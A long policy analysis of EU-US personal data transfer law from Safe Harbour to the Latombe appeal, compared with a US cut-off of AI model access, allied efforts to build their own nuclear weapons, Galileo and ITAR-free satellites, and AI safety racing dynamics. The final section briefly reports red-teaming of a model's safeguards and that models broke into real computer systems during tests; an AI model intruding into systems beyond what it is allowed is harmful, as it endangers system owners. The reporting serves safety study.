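EU law has restricted exports of personal data since 1995, because a company could otherwise escape European privacy rules by moving the data abroad. The simplest lawful way to export it is under an adequacy decision, a European Commission ruling that another country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have one, so a Spanish hotel can send its guest list to a booking company in Osaka much as it would to one in Lyon.

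If a country has no adequacy decision, the company exporting the data must arrange the protection itself. Most use standard contract clauses, which the Commission writes and both sender and recipient sign. The recipient promises to handle the data by European standards, and the people concerned can enforce many of those promises in court. The law also allows some occasional transfers, such as sending a traveller's name to a hotel in New York.

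The EU treats another country's data protection as adequate only if it is "essentially equivalent" to its own. In *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, a 2020 judgment usually called Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice explained that the other country's rules need not be identical, but its laws or international commitments must in fact protect people to that level. The test covers what the other country's government can do with the data. The court held that EU law applied to Facebook's commercial transfers even though American intelligence agencies might read the data later. American surveillance law can therefore determine whether a Belgian shop may use an American newsletter service.

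American officials have long complained of a double standard. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so the Court of Justice can examine American interception more fully than interception that a French or German agency carries out itself. The complaint has some merit, although European agencies also answer to national courts and the European Court of Human Rights.

While an adequacy decision stands, national regulators may not block transfers because they consider the country's data protection inadequate. They must still investigate complaints. If they share the complainant's doubts, they can go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Only the Court of Justice can strike the decision down, though the Commission can withdraw it.

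### Schrems I and the end of Safe Harbour

The first American arrangement, Safe Harbour, dated from July 2000. According to the CJEU's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), a company joined by publicly promising to follow a set of privacy principles and notifying the US Commerce Department. It also had to be under the authority of an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. European regulators could suspend data transfers to a member company only in narrow cases, for example if an American body had already found a violation.

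Max Schrems, an Austrian law student and Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection regulator in June 2013, weeks after the first Snowden documents appeared. Facebook's European company, based in Ireland, sent users' data to servers in the United States. According to EUbusiness, the regulator rejected the complaint because the European Commission had already found that the United States protected data adequately. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the regulator was right.

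On 6 October 2015 the judges ruled that it was not, and that Safe Harbour was invalid. The Commission had never established that American law protected the data. It had looked only at the Safe Harbour principles, which bound the member companies but not the US government. The companies also had to set those principles aside whenever American national security law required it. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges therefore did not need to examine the principles.

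In Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice set two limits that have shaped every later case. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 October 2015, C-362/14, Schrems (Safe Harbor)*, a state violates the essence of the right to private life if it has general access to the content of people's communications without any suspicion, and the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no legal remedy. American officials replied that PRISM collected the messages of selected targets rather than everybody's.

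The ruling took effect at once for the more than 4,000 companies in Safe Harbour. European regulators gave Washington and Brussels until the end of January 2016 to find a solution before starting coordinated enforcement. In June 2016 the Hamburg regulator fined three companies, including Adobe, a total of €28,000 for still relying on Safe Harbour after the ruling.

### Privacy Shield and Schrems II

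The two sides announced a replacement, Privacy Shield, in February 2016, and the Commission adopted it on 12 July. Companies still certified themselves, but under stricter rules. On surveillance, Washington gave written assurances that intelligence agencies' access to the data was limited, and agreed to a joint annual review and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Congress also passed the Judicial Redress Act, which let citizens of approved countries sue some federal agencies over their records but did little about intelligence surveillance.

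The US government kept Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM. Under it, a special court approved general procedures for a year at a time but did not approve individual targets. The ombudsperson was an under secretary of state, a post now held by Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica. The first Trump administration did not fill that post permanently until June 2019.

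Schrems had meanwhile resumed his complaint. According to the CJEU, Facebook told the Irish regulator that it sent much of its data under standard contract clauses, so Schrems challenged those transfers too. The Irish courts again referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on 16 July 2020.

The judges struck down Privacy Shield because American law failed on both limits from 2015. Section 702 did not restrict surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, and Europeans could not go to an American court to enforce President Obama's 2014 directive on surveillance. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office was part of the State Department and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The judges refused to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transitional period.

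Standard contract clauses remained valid, but new conditions made them much harder to use. A contract cannot bind the American government, so the sender must check, case by case, whether the law in the recipient's country allows the recipient to honor the clauses. If it doesn't, the sender must add its own protections or stop the transfer. If the sender does neither, the regulator must suspend or ban the transfer.

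The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, then advised companies on what extra protection would work. Encryption is enough if a company only stores a backup in the United States and keeps the key in Europe. But most businesses rent cloud services whose American provider has to read the data to do its job, and the board could think of no technical measure that would protect that data from agencies with excessive powers.

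### The fine on Meta

On 22 May 2023 the Irish regulator announced a €1.2 billion fine against Meta, Facebook's parent company, for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States after Schrems II. The fine was the largest under the GDPR at the time, but equaled about four days of Meta's 2022 revenue. The regulator had proposed suspending the transfers without a fine. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board ordered the Irish regulator to impose one.

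Meta had five months to stop new transfers and six to stop unlawfully storing data it had already sent. The company had told investors that without a new agreement it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. On 10 July, three months before the first deadline, the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, so Meta could continue the transfers. Schrems had complained just over ten years earlier, and Facebook had kept transferring data throughout.

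In August 2024 the Dutch regulator also fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without a valid legal basis for more than two years. Uber and Meta both appealed their fines. The Commission broke the rules as well. *L'arroseur arrosé* (Wery, 2025) describes a January 2025 judgment that required the Commission to pay €400 to a German visitor to one of its websites. A "log in with Facebook" button on the site had sent the visitor's internet address to Meta in March 2022, when no adequacy decision was in force.

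### The third agreement and the Latombe judgment

The 2023 decision approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The United States had prepared for it with Executive Order 14086, signed by President Biden on 7 October 2022, whose terms closely followed the Court's objections. The judges had found that surveillance went beyond what was necessary, so the order required agencies to collect foreign communications only when necessary and proportionate to one of a list of national security objectives. They had also found the ombudsperson too weak, so the order led to the creation of a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies.

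A German who suspects American surveillance complains to a German regulator, which passes the complaint on. An official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates, and the complainant can then ask a panel of three judges to review the case. The panel can order an agency to delete data. The complainant does not attend the review and never learns whether surveillance took place, because the answer is worded the same way in either case.

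Washington again kept Section 702 and bulk collection, in which agencies gather communications without choosing targets first. The president can also secretly update the list of objectives for bulk collection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, points out that the review court is part of the Justice Department and that its independence depends on an order a president can change at any time.

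Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's lower court, the General Court, to annul the decision. He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The court rejected the case, T-553/23, on 3 September 2025. It accepted that the review court was independent enough, because the attorney general could dismiss its judges only for cause and neither the attorney general nor the agencies could improperly influence them. It also held that agencies did not need prior approval for bulk collection if a court could review their work afterwards.

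The General Court judged the framework by the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it. It therefore did not take into account the Trump administration's removal of the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on 27 January 2025. The board, an American agency, checks that counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. The framework relied on it to advise on the choice of review court judges and to report on how well the complaints system worked. The removals left the board with one member, too few to act. Two of the former members won a ruling that their dismissal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling.

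### Where the framework stands in December 2026

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. The first is that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges leave the court open to influence, and the second is that an executive order is not a proper law on which to found a court. The third is that bulk collection needs approval in advance, which Latombe supports with earlier European rulings on mass surveillance. The fourth concerns the president's power to change the objectives in secret.

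Ireland and the United States are parties to Latombe's case. The Court of Justice has also allowed Microsoft to take part on the Commission's side (ServerNews, *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США*, 2026). Latombe was still waiting for a judgment on 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). The General Court did not decide whether he had the right to sue, so the Court of Justice could dismiss the case on that point and leave the framework's validity open.

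If the Court of Justice reaches the main questions, the Commission seems at real risk of losing, since the court struck down both earlier arrangements. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework "politically fragile" even after the General Court upheld it.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The ruling created another problem for the framework, because the FTC enforces companies' promises under it and EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection. noyb counted 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC and called on the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July the European Data Protection Board asked for a review.

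Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible, told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Her American counterpart, Alex Greenstein, expected no practical effect because the FTC could still enforce the law. They may be right about most complaints, which companies and arbitrators settle before the FTC becomes involved. But neither answered the legal objection that the president can now dismiss a commissioner whose decisions he dislikes. Schrems is preparing a case on this ground. The Commission's next evaluation of the framework is due in 2027, according to Euronews.

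Section 702 has lapsed, for reasons that had little to do with Europe. Congress could not agree on a renewal, partly because many members wanted to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans' messages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) dates the repeal to 12 June, the same day the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5.

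Surveillance continues under existing court orders, which run until 17 March 2027. Michigan Public (2026) reported that agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under the law, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law this year.

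If Congress does nothing, agencies working with American internet companies will generally need a separate court order for each target, and evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect an ordinary European better than any of the three transatlantic agreements has. But the agencies could still intercept communications outside the United States under presidential authority. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

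The number of people under surveillance grew throughout the dispute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 89,000 targets under Section 702 in 2013 and about 292,000 in 2024. European judges changed the rules for handling complaints and the stated limits on collection, but there is no sign that they reduced the scale of surveillance.

### A shop's customer records, 2014 to 2026

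A hypothetical bicycle shop in Ghent with eight employees has kept its customers' names, addresses and orders since January 2014 with an American company that also sends its newsletter. The data and the provider have stayed the same, but the legal basis for sending the records has changed four times.

| Period | Legal basis | What the shop had to do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to 6 October 2015 | Safe Harbour | Check that the provider had certified itself |
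| 6 October 2015 to 12 July 2016 | Standard contract clauses | Sign the clauses with the provider |
| 12 July 2016 to 16 July 2020 | Privacy Shield | Check that the provider had joined the new scheme |
| 16 July 2020 to 10 July 2023 | Standard contract clauses, with conditions | Assess American surveillance law, add protection or stop |
| Since 10 July 2023 | Data Privacy Framework | Check that the provider has joined |

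The changes in 2015 and 2016 were a nuisance. A large provider would have had the clauses ready, and the owner could have accepted them in a few minutes. Privacy Shield then took several weeks to start working, because companies could join only from August 2016.

The situation became much worse after July 2020. The owner was supposed to judge whether American intelligence law let the newsletter company keep its promises, a question that had occupied the EU's highest court. Encryption did not help, because the company had to read the customers' addresses to send them anything. The shop also had to replace its old clauses with a new version by the end of 2022.

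On a strict reading, the shop should have stopped, but most businesses in its position carried on and few heard from a regulator. In March 2021 the Bavarian regulator examined a company that had used the American service Mailchimp to send newsletters. It found the transfers unlawful because the company had not considered whether they needed extra protection, but it imposed no fine because the company had used the service only twice and agreed to stop. The Ghent shop could have moved to a European newsletter service at modest cost, as some companies did.

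The shop's legal position has been more secure since July 2023 if its supplier is one of the more than 3,700 organisations that, according to Duball, had joined the framework by November 2026. If the Court of Justice rules for Latombe, the shop will go back to relying on the clauses. Its position would then depend on whether regulators thought Executive Order 14086 had solved the problems of 2020, and a ruling against the framework might well mean it had not.

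### Data transfers and model access compared

When the bank in Frankfurt sends a customer's letter to Fable 5, the letter travels to the United States, and that data transfer needs a basis in EU law. The answer comes from a model that American law controls. The EU can therefore interrupt the service by blocking the transfer, and the United States can do so by restricting access to the model.

The bank can stop sending data out of Europe. A German regulator can order it to stop if the transfer relies on clauses that the recipient cannot honour, and the Court of Justice can invalidate the adequacy decision for everyone. The US Commerce Department, however, can cut off access to the model with one letter, as it did in June. The Commission can also take a model off the European market under the AI Act, but that would only be another way for Europeans to lose access.

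No European court can order the American government to let a model be supplied. A court in Frankfurt could hear a claim that Anthropic had broken its contract with the bank, and might award damages if the contract did not excuse the company. EU competition law goes further. In 2004 the Commission used it to order Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to connect to its software, and the EU courts upheld the order. American law allowed Microsoft to comply, whereas in June Anthropic would have committed a crime in the United States by obeying such an order.

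Data blocks and model shutdowns also hurt different people. When Europe blocks data, European companies pay for lawyers and new suppliers, and American companies pay fines and may lose customers, which gives them a reason to lobby Washington for a settlement. A model shutdown also loses the American supplier money, but its European customers lose the service immediately, which never happened to the shop in Ghent. Neither government pays much directly in either case.

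European law determines whether data may leave Europe, even though the data is then subject to American law. An American company that ignored a European ban would risk fines on its European business, so the Court of Justice can give American surveillance law commercial consequences. But American law determines whether companies can sell access to American models at all, because the weights are in the United States, as are the people who would go to prison for breaking that law.

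The greatest difference between the data-transfer rulings and a block on an AI model may be speed. Schrems won twice, and both rulings took effect at once, but Facebook's data kept flowing because regulators took years to act on them. Anthropic's customers lost both models within hours. Companies can usually continue a legally doubtful data transfer while judges decide, but customers can't keep using a blocked model in the meantime.

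Europe could threaten to stop data transfers unless Washington guaranteed access to models, but the law gives it little room to do so. An adequacy decision depends on how well the other country protects personal data, so the Commission could not properly withdraw one over a dispute about AI, or keep an unjustified one in return for access. Stopping transfers would also hurt Europeans, because many businesses send personal data to American models and would be cut off from them much as they were by the June order. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Italy in 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable for about four weeks, longer than the June shutdown, after the country's regulator objected to how OpenAI used personal data.

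### What carries over to AI

Brussels and Washington have concluded three data agreements since 2000, and each has been challenged in a European court. Replacing Safe Harbour took nine months, and replacing Privacy Shield took three years. Negotiators would probably need to revise an agreement on model access at least as often, because models change much faster than surveillance law does.

Washington made concessions when the Court of Justice identified a specific defect and American companies stood to lose business if it was not fixed. As a direct result of Schrems II, a review court with binding powers replaced an ombudsperson without powers. The Commission also had an unusual advantage in those talks because it could truthfully tell the Americans that the Court would strike down a weak agreement. It had no similar argument when Roberto Viola asked for guaranteed access to models in June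 2026.

The executive branch made almost all the concessions on surveillance, through letters, directives and orders that Congress did not write into law. An American guarantee on AI would probably take the same form at first. Such promises can outlast a change of government. Executive Order 14086 was still in place when noyb criticised it in June 2026, nearly 18 months into President Trump's second term. But the oversight board and the independence of the FTC, on which the Commission had also relied, were both undermined by disputes inside the United States over the president's power to dismiss officials. Europe could lose an AI guarantee in the same way, even if no one in Washington decided to break it.

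Most of the scrutiny of the data agreements came from private citizens. The Commission approved all three and defended them in court, and it still defends the third. It wanted the trade to continue and had little interest in finding fault. It might judge an American promise on AI just as generously, and Europeans could not challenge that promise in the EU courts unless EU law made access to a model depend on it.

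Many of the companies that came through 2020 best had signed standard contract clauses while Privacy Shield was still in force, so they already had a second legal basis, if a shaky one, when it was struck down. Other businesses can copy this habit. For the Frankfurt bank, the equivalent is an approved fallback model, though keeping one ready costs more than signing the clauses, which cost almost nothing.

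## When allies built their own technology: nuclear weapons, satellites and navigation

After 2013, most European customers stayed with American cloud companies, and most businesses kept sending data across the Atlantic. In three other fields, allies replaced American technology that Washington had denied or might deny them. Britain built an atomic bomb after Congress cut off its access to nuclear information in 1946. The EU built the Galileo navigation system because the American military controlled GPS. European manufacturers redesigned satellites to avoid American parts and the export rules that came with them. Britain still has nuclear weapons and Galileo still operates, but the manufacturers gave up on satellites without American parts after about a decade.

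### Britain's bomb

Britain started ahead of the United States. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out in detail how to build a uranium bomb. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they had the better science and showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them, and wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. In August 1943 Winston Churchill agreed to merge the two projects under the Quebec Agreement, which required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb.

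A year later Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt told nobody in his government and died in April 1945. When a British officer raised the agreement that June, American officials could not find their copy.

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. Anyone who passed restricted nuclear data to another country could face the death penalty, and Congress made no exception for Britain, which had helped produce the data. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, had spied for the Soviet Union. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

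In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. They knew Britain could not afford it and left the spending ministers out of the meeting, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022). An official later recalled that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted the bomb "whatever it costs". NATO did not exist yet, so Britain could not count on American protection.

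Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build it. Churchill, by then prime minister again, told the House of Commons he was astonished that the previous government had spent "well over £100 million" without Parliament being aware of it (Hansard, 1952). The UK Defence Journal puts the cost at roughly 11% of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952.

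While the work went on, Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Under the same deal, made in January 1948, it let the Americans have more of the uranium that the two countries were buying from the Belgian Congo, and got some technical information in return. Brown notes that the United States then had what it wanted from the deal, so it had little reason to offer more. In February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a senior British nuclear scientist, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended any small chance of a joint programme.

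Churchill told the Commons in 1952 that Britain's atomic test would lead to a much closer exchange of information with the United States. It did not, because the United States tested a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, four weeks later. Britain decided in 1954 to build one too. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 made Americans feel vulnerable, which helped Britain's case for cooperation. The new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts, and Eisenhower agreed.

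American scientists still wanted to know what Britain could do. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* describes a meeting in Albuquerque at which the Americans had orders only to listen. They had little interest in the designs Britain had already tested, but they were impressed by an untested design for a two-stage hydrogen bomb, which the British had worked out with hardly any computers. The 1992 article argues that none of Britain's 1957 tests was of a true hydrogen bomb, but the UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme* dates the first successful tests to 1957 and 1958.

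Congress amended the McMahon Act in July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The U.S. Code still allows the exchange of weapons data only with a country that has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons itself. Britain could not have met that condition without its own programme. But its first atomic test, more than five years earlier, had won it little American cooperation, so Sputnik and Britain's work on the hydrogen bomb probably mattered more.

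The agreement ended 12 years of separation and made Britain dependent on the United States again. From 1958 the United States gave Britain detailed designs for American hydrogen bombs. Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and joined an American missile project, Skybolt. President Kennedy cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and delays, which left Britain with no replacement for its ageing bombers until he agreed to supply Polaris missiles. Britain now buys American Trident missiles, though it builds its own warheads and submarines.

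British officials knew that this access was conditional. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a 1987 memo to the defence secretary that described the exchange as "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing, the United States withdrew support from everything except basic technology. The two governments removed the agreement's last expiry date in 2024, but the earlier experience suggests that Britain must keep its own expertise to benefit fully from the agreement.

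### Galileo

The US Department of Defense runs GPS and lets anyone use it free of charge. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. European ships, aircraft and emergency services were coming to rely on a system that a foreign military could degrade or switch off. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) gives this dependence as the political motive for Galileo, the EU's own satellite navigation system. It also gives two other motives. The EU expected Galileo to make money and to be the most advanced system available.

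The Pentagon objected to Galileo just as European ministers were about to vote on its funding. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's signals would overlay a new GPS military signal (AFP 2001). In a war, the United States might want to jam every navigation signal in an area except its own. If an encrypted Galileo signal used the same frequencies, American forces could not jam it without disrupting their own signal.

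On 7 December six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for Galileo's development, according to Dombey (2001). The cost may have influenced them as much as the letter did. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned such projects. General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, replied that Washington objected only on security grounds (The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*). But in March 2002 the US State Department also listed trade concerns, including a fear that Europe would force people to buy Galileo equipment.

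European governments released the money that same month. In June 2004 the EU and the United States signed an agreement that largely met both sides' needs. Europe changed its encrypted signal to keep it separate from the American military one, so either side could jam the other's signals locally without losing its own. They also agreed on a common design for civilian signals, so cheap receivers could easily use both systems. Talks had begun before Europe committed to Galileo, but Washington had more reason to settle once the system was going ahead.

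Galileo was very late, mainly because the plan for paying for it failed. In November 2000 the European Commission expected the system to cost €3.3 billion and start commercial operation in 2008, with no public subsidies after 2007. A private company was supposed to build most of it, run it and recover the cost from users. Talks on this partnership collapsed in early 2007, and auditors called the proposal unrealistic. One difficulty was that GPS was free. The EU took over the cost, but at the end of 2008 it had no operational satellites, and the estimate for the development phase had nearly doubled to €2.1 billion.

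The auditors also blamed governments for delaying decisions in order to protect their own industries. Galileo opened to the public in December 2016, eight years late. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that French auditors did not expect completion until 2021. They put the cost at $14.2 billion against an original budget of $5 billion, according to Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule*. Another estimate, €10 billion for the first full set of satellites, is also about three times the starting figure.

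People use Galileo because it costs them nothing. Phones combine its signals with those of GPS, so nobody had to give up the American system. Customers of Microsoft's German cloud, by contrast, had to pay more for protection they rarely noticed. The EU also now requires new car models and smartphones to work with Galileo, which is close to what the State Department feared in 2002, but cooperation with the United States continued.

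### Satellites without American parts

Washington regulated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the time after 1976. In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules for civilian technology. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. The American manufacturers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes of this and an earlier failure. Congress feared the advice would improve China's missiles, and in 1998 it passed a law returning satellites to the arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

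The law took effect in 1999 and also affected foreign companies. A French satellite with one controlled American part needed US permission for export, and in practice it could not be launched on a Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* estimates that China's launch prices were up to 40% lower than those of Western competitors.

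Buyers also avoided waiting for an American licence. According to Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006), American firms complained that foreign governments set deadlines that bidders needing ITAR approval could not meet. Alcatel carried much of the commercial risk, although the European Space Agency paid for work on European replacements for American components.

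American manufacturers did lose market share. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) cites a 2007 US government study that found their share of the world market fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Washington think tank CSIS reported a fall from 83% to 50%, and Breaking Defense quoted a later CSIS figure that showed a drop from about 70% to under 30% by 2008. The starting points differ so much that the estimates must define the market differently.

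Companies surveyed for the 2007 study said licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or 17% of the American total. The industry's trade association estimated the loss at $21 billion over a decade. Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules.

Hoffner accepts that the licences were costly but doubts that ITAR-free satellites took much of the market. The American share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the strict rules still applied. The earlier fall coincided with the telecoms crash, which bankrupted several satellite companies. Hoffner also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Most satellites counted in 1996–98 were therefore ordered under an earlier version of the arms rules, so sales in those years are a poor guide to a market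 without controls.

The same delay applies to Alcatel, whose first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until 2005. The Space Review makes the popular claim that American policy helped the company double its market share from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, but the ITAR-free satellite could explain that growth only if the figures count orders.

The recovery to 69% is strong evidence for Hoffner, but if the total includes satellites for the American government, military orders could have raised the share while foreign customers stayed away. A. Thomas Young, who co-chaired a CSIS working group on the subject, told Congress that the controls had led other countries, such as India, to build their own space industries sooner (Young, 2009). Several members of the group worked for American space companies, but the concern went beyond sales, since former partners no longer saw the United States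 as their first choice.

The European alternative also contained American parts. US investigators found that Aeroflex, a New York supplier, had sold components for Alcatel's main ITAR-free satellite model without the necessary licence, and Aeroflex paid an $8 million fine. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had dropped the product line.

In November 2014 the United States moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules. Robert Gates, the defence secretary who started the reform, had complained in 2010 that European companies were using ITAR-free products to attract customers and engineers. Hoffner thinks that shrinking defence budgets mattered more than this competition, and that Congress agreed to the change because the ban on sending any American part to China stayed in place. European manufacturers got easier access to American components 15 years after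 the strict rules began, but still could not use them in a satellite for a Chinese customer.

### Could allies do the same with frontier AI?

The requirements for Britain's bomb and the EU's Galileo navigation system changed little during development. A bomb of the kind that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 could still destroy a city in 1952, and a ship needed much the same accuracy from Galileo in 2016 as in 2008. The requirements for a frontier model keep rising, because it has to match the latest releases from the best American laboratories. If development costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, a frontier model will cost about 43 times as much after three years, roughly the time between Alcatel's first advertisement and its first launch. That trend may slow, but a model delivered eight years late, as Galileo was, would be obsolete.

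Some uses of AI, such as sorting the Frankfurt bank's letters, don't get harder over time, while others, such as defending its network, do. Britain's nuclear program faced both kinds of demand. The bomb it tested in 1952 was good enough to threaten an enemy, but the United States had moved on to the hydrogen bomb and saw little reason to trade nuclear information.

Governments paid for the two projects that lasted, the British bomb and Galileo. The British government was the bomb's only customer and had decided to build it regardless of cost. Galileo made little progress until the EU stopped waiting for private investors. Like the original plan for Galileo, the EU's AI gigafactories depend mostly on private money. Their prospects are better because customers already pay for computing time, but those customers can also buy it from American companies.

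Ministries and armies have the strongest reasons to want a European model, and they could make multi-year commitments to buy one, but the scale of AI spending makes it difficult to build. The five big American technology companies now spend about as much on data centres and equipment in six days as Galileo's first full set of satellites cost.

The earlier projects also had years to recover their cost. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite was designed to work for 15 years, and Britain could keep making plutonium in the same reactors as its bomb designs improved. But an AI model can fall behind within months of release. Data centre buildings, power connections and the skills of the people who train models last much longer, which is a reason to spend on them even if Europe's first models disappoint.

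Britain's greatest advantage was that its scientists had worked on the American bomb and kept that knowledge after Congress cut off their access to new documents. Europe and Canada likewise have researchers who know how to train large models, some of whom have worked at American companies. But American companies can hire these researchers at salaries that few European employers can match, whereas Britain's bomb designers had no comparable market for their skills.

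Supplies are a bigger weakness. Britain had its own claim on uranium from the Congo, which gave it both reactor fuel and bargaining power. European AI developers need American chips, and replacing those chips would be much harder than removing Aeroflex's components from a satellite, which Alcatel failed to do.

An ally might gain something by getting close to the frontier without reaching it. The 1958 law rewarded "substantial progress", and the United States gave up less by sharing with a country that already knew most of the secrets. After the Soviet Union tested an advanced bomb in 1953, Eisenhower told Congress that the McMahon Act was obsolete because American secrecy kept from allies information that the main enemy already had. Allies could make the same argument whenever a Chinese open-weight model matches one that Washington has withheld from them. That argument would not help them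 get a model like Mythos 5 while the United States still had a clear lead.

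## What each response would do to AI safety standards

In this section, "safety standards" means testing models before release, reporting incidents, protecting model weights from theft, and limiting dangerous uses. If allies built a frontier model, they would add a competitor to an industry that already struggles to test its products before selling them. Allies could also affect safety by enforcing their own laws, relying on American tests, or running joint tests.

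Anthropic applies all four to its Claude models in some form. Anthropic says its own staff, private testers, the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Classifiers limit what customers can do with the model, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Laws in the EU and some American states now require parts of this work, but companies do much of it voluntarily and could stop.

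### Would another competitor make AI more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can erode safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

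A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at zero enmity it does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so the extra chance is worth about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The cut therefore benefits the team, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the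 risk of disaster is 50%.

With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team therefore loses 0.002 from the same cut instead of 0.005, so the teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2. In general, they settle at a safety level equal to µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
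|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |

A European team would make a race between two others much more dangerous by joining, but if five teams were already competing, it would add only three to seven percentage points to the risk. Mistrust matters more in this example, where doubling the enmity among five teams raises the risk from 60% to 80%. The June shutdown could do more damage by making allies and Americans see each other more as rivals than by prompting Europe to build a model.

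The effect also depends on how close the new team is to the leader. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if the second team's capability is 0.5. A European team with a capability of 0.2 would not change this, but one with a capability of 0.8 would lead the leader to cut its safety level to 0.1. Europe is now closer to the first case, so its current projects probably put little pressure on American companies.

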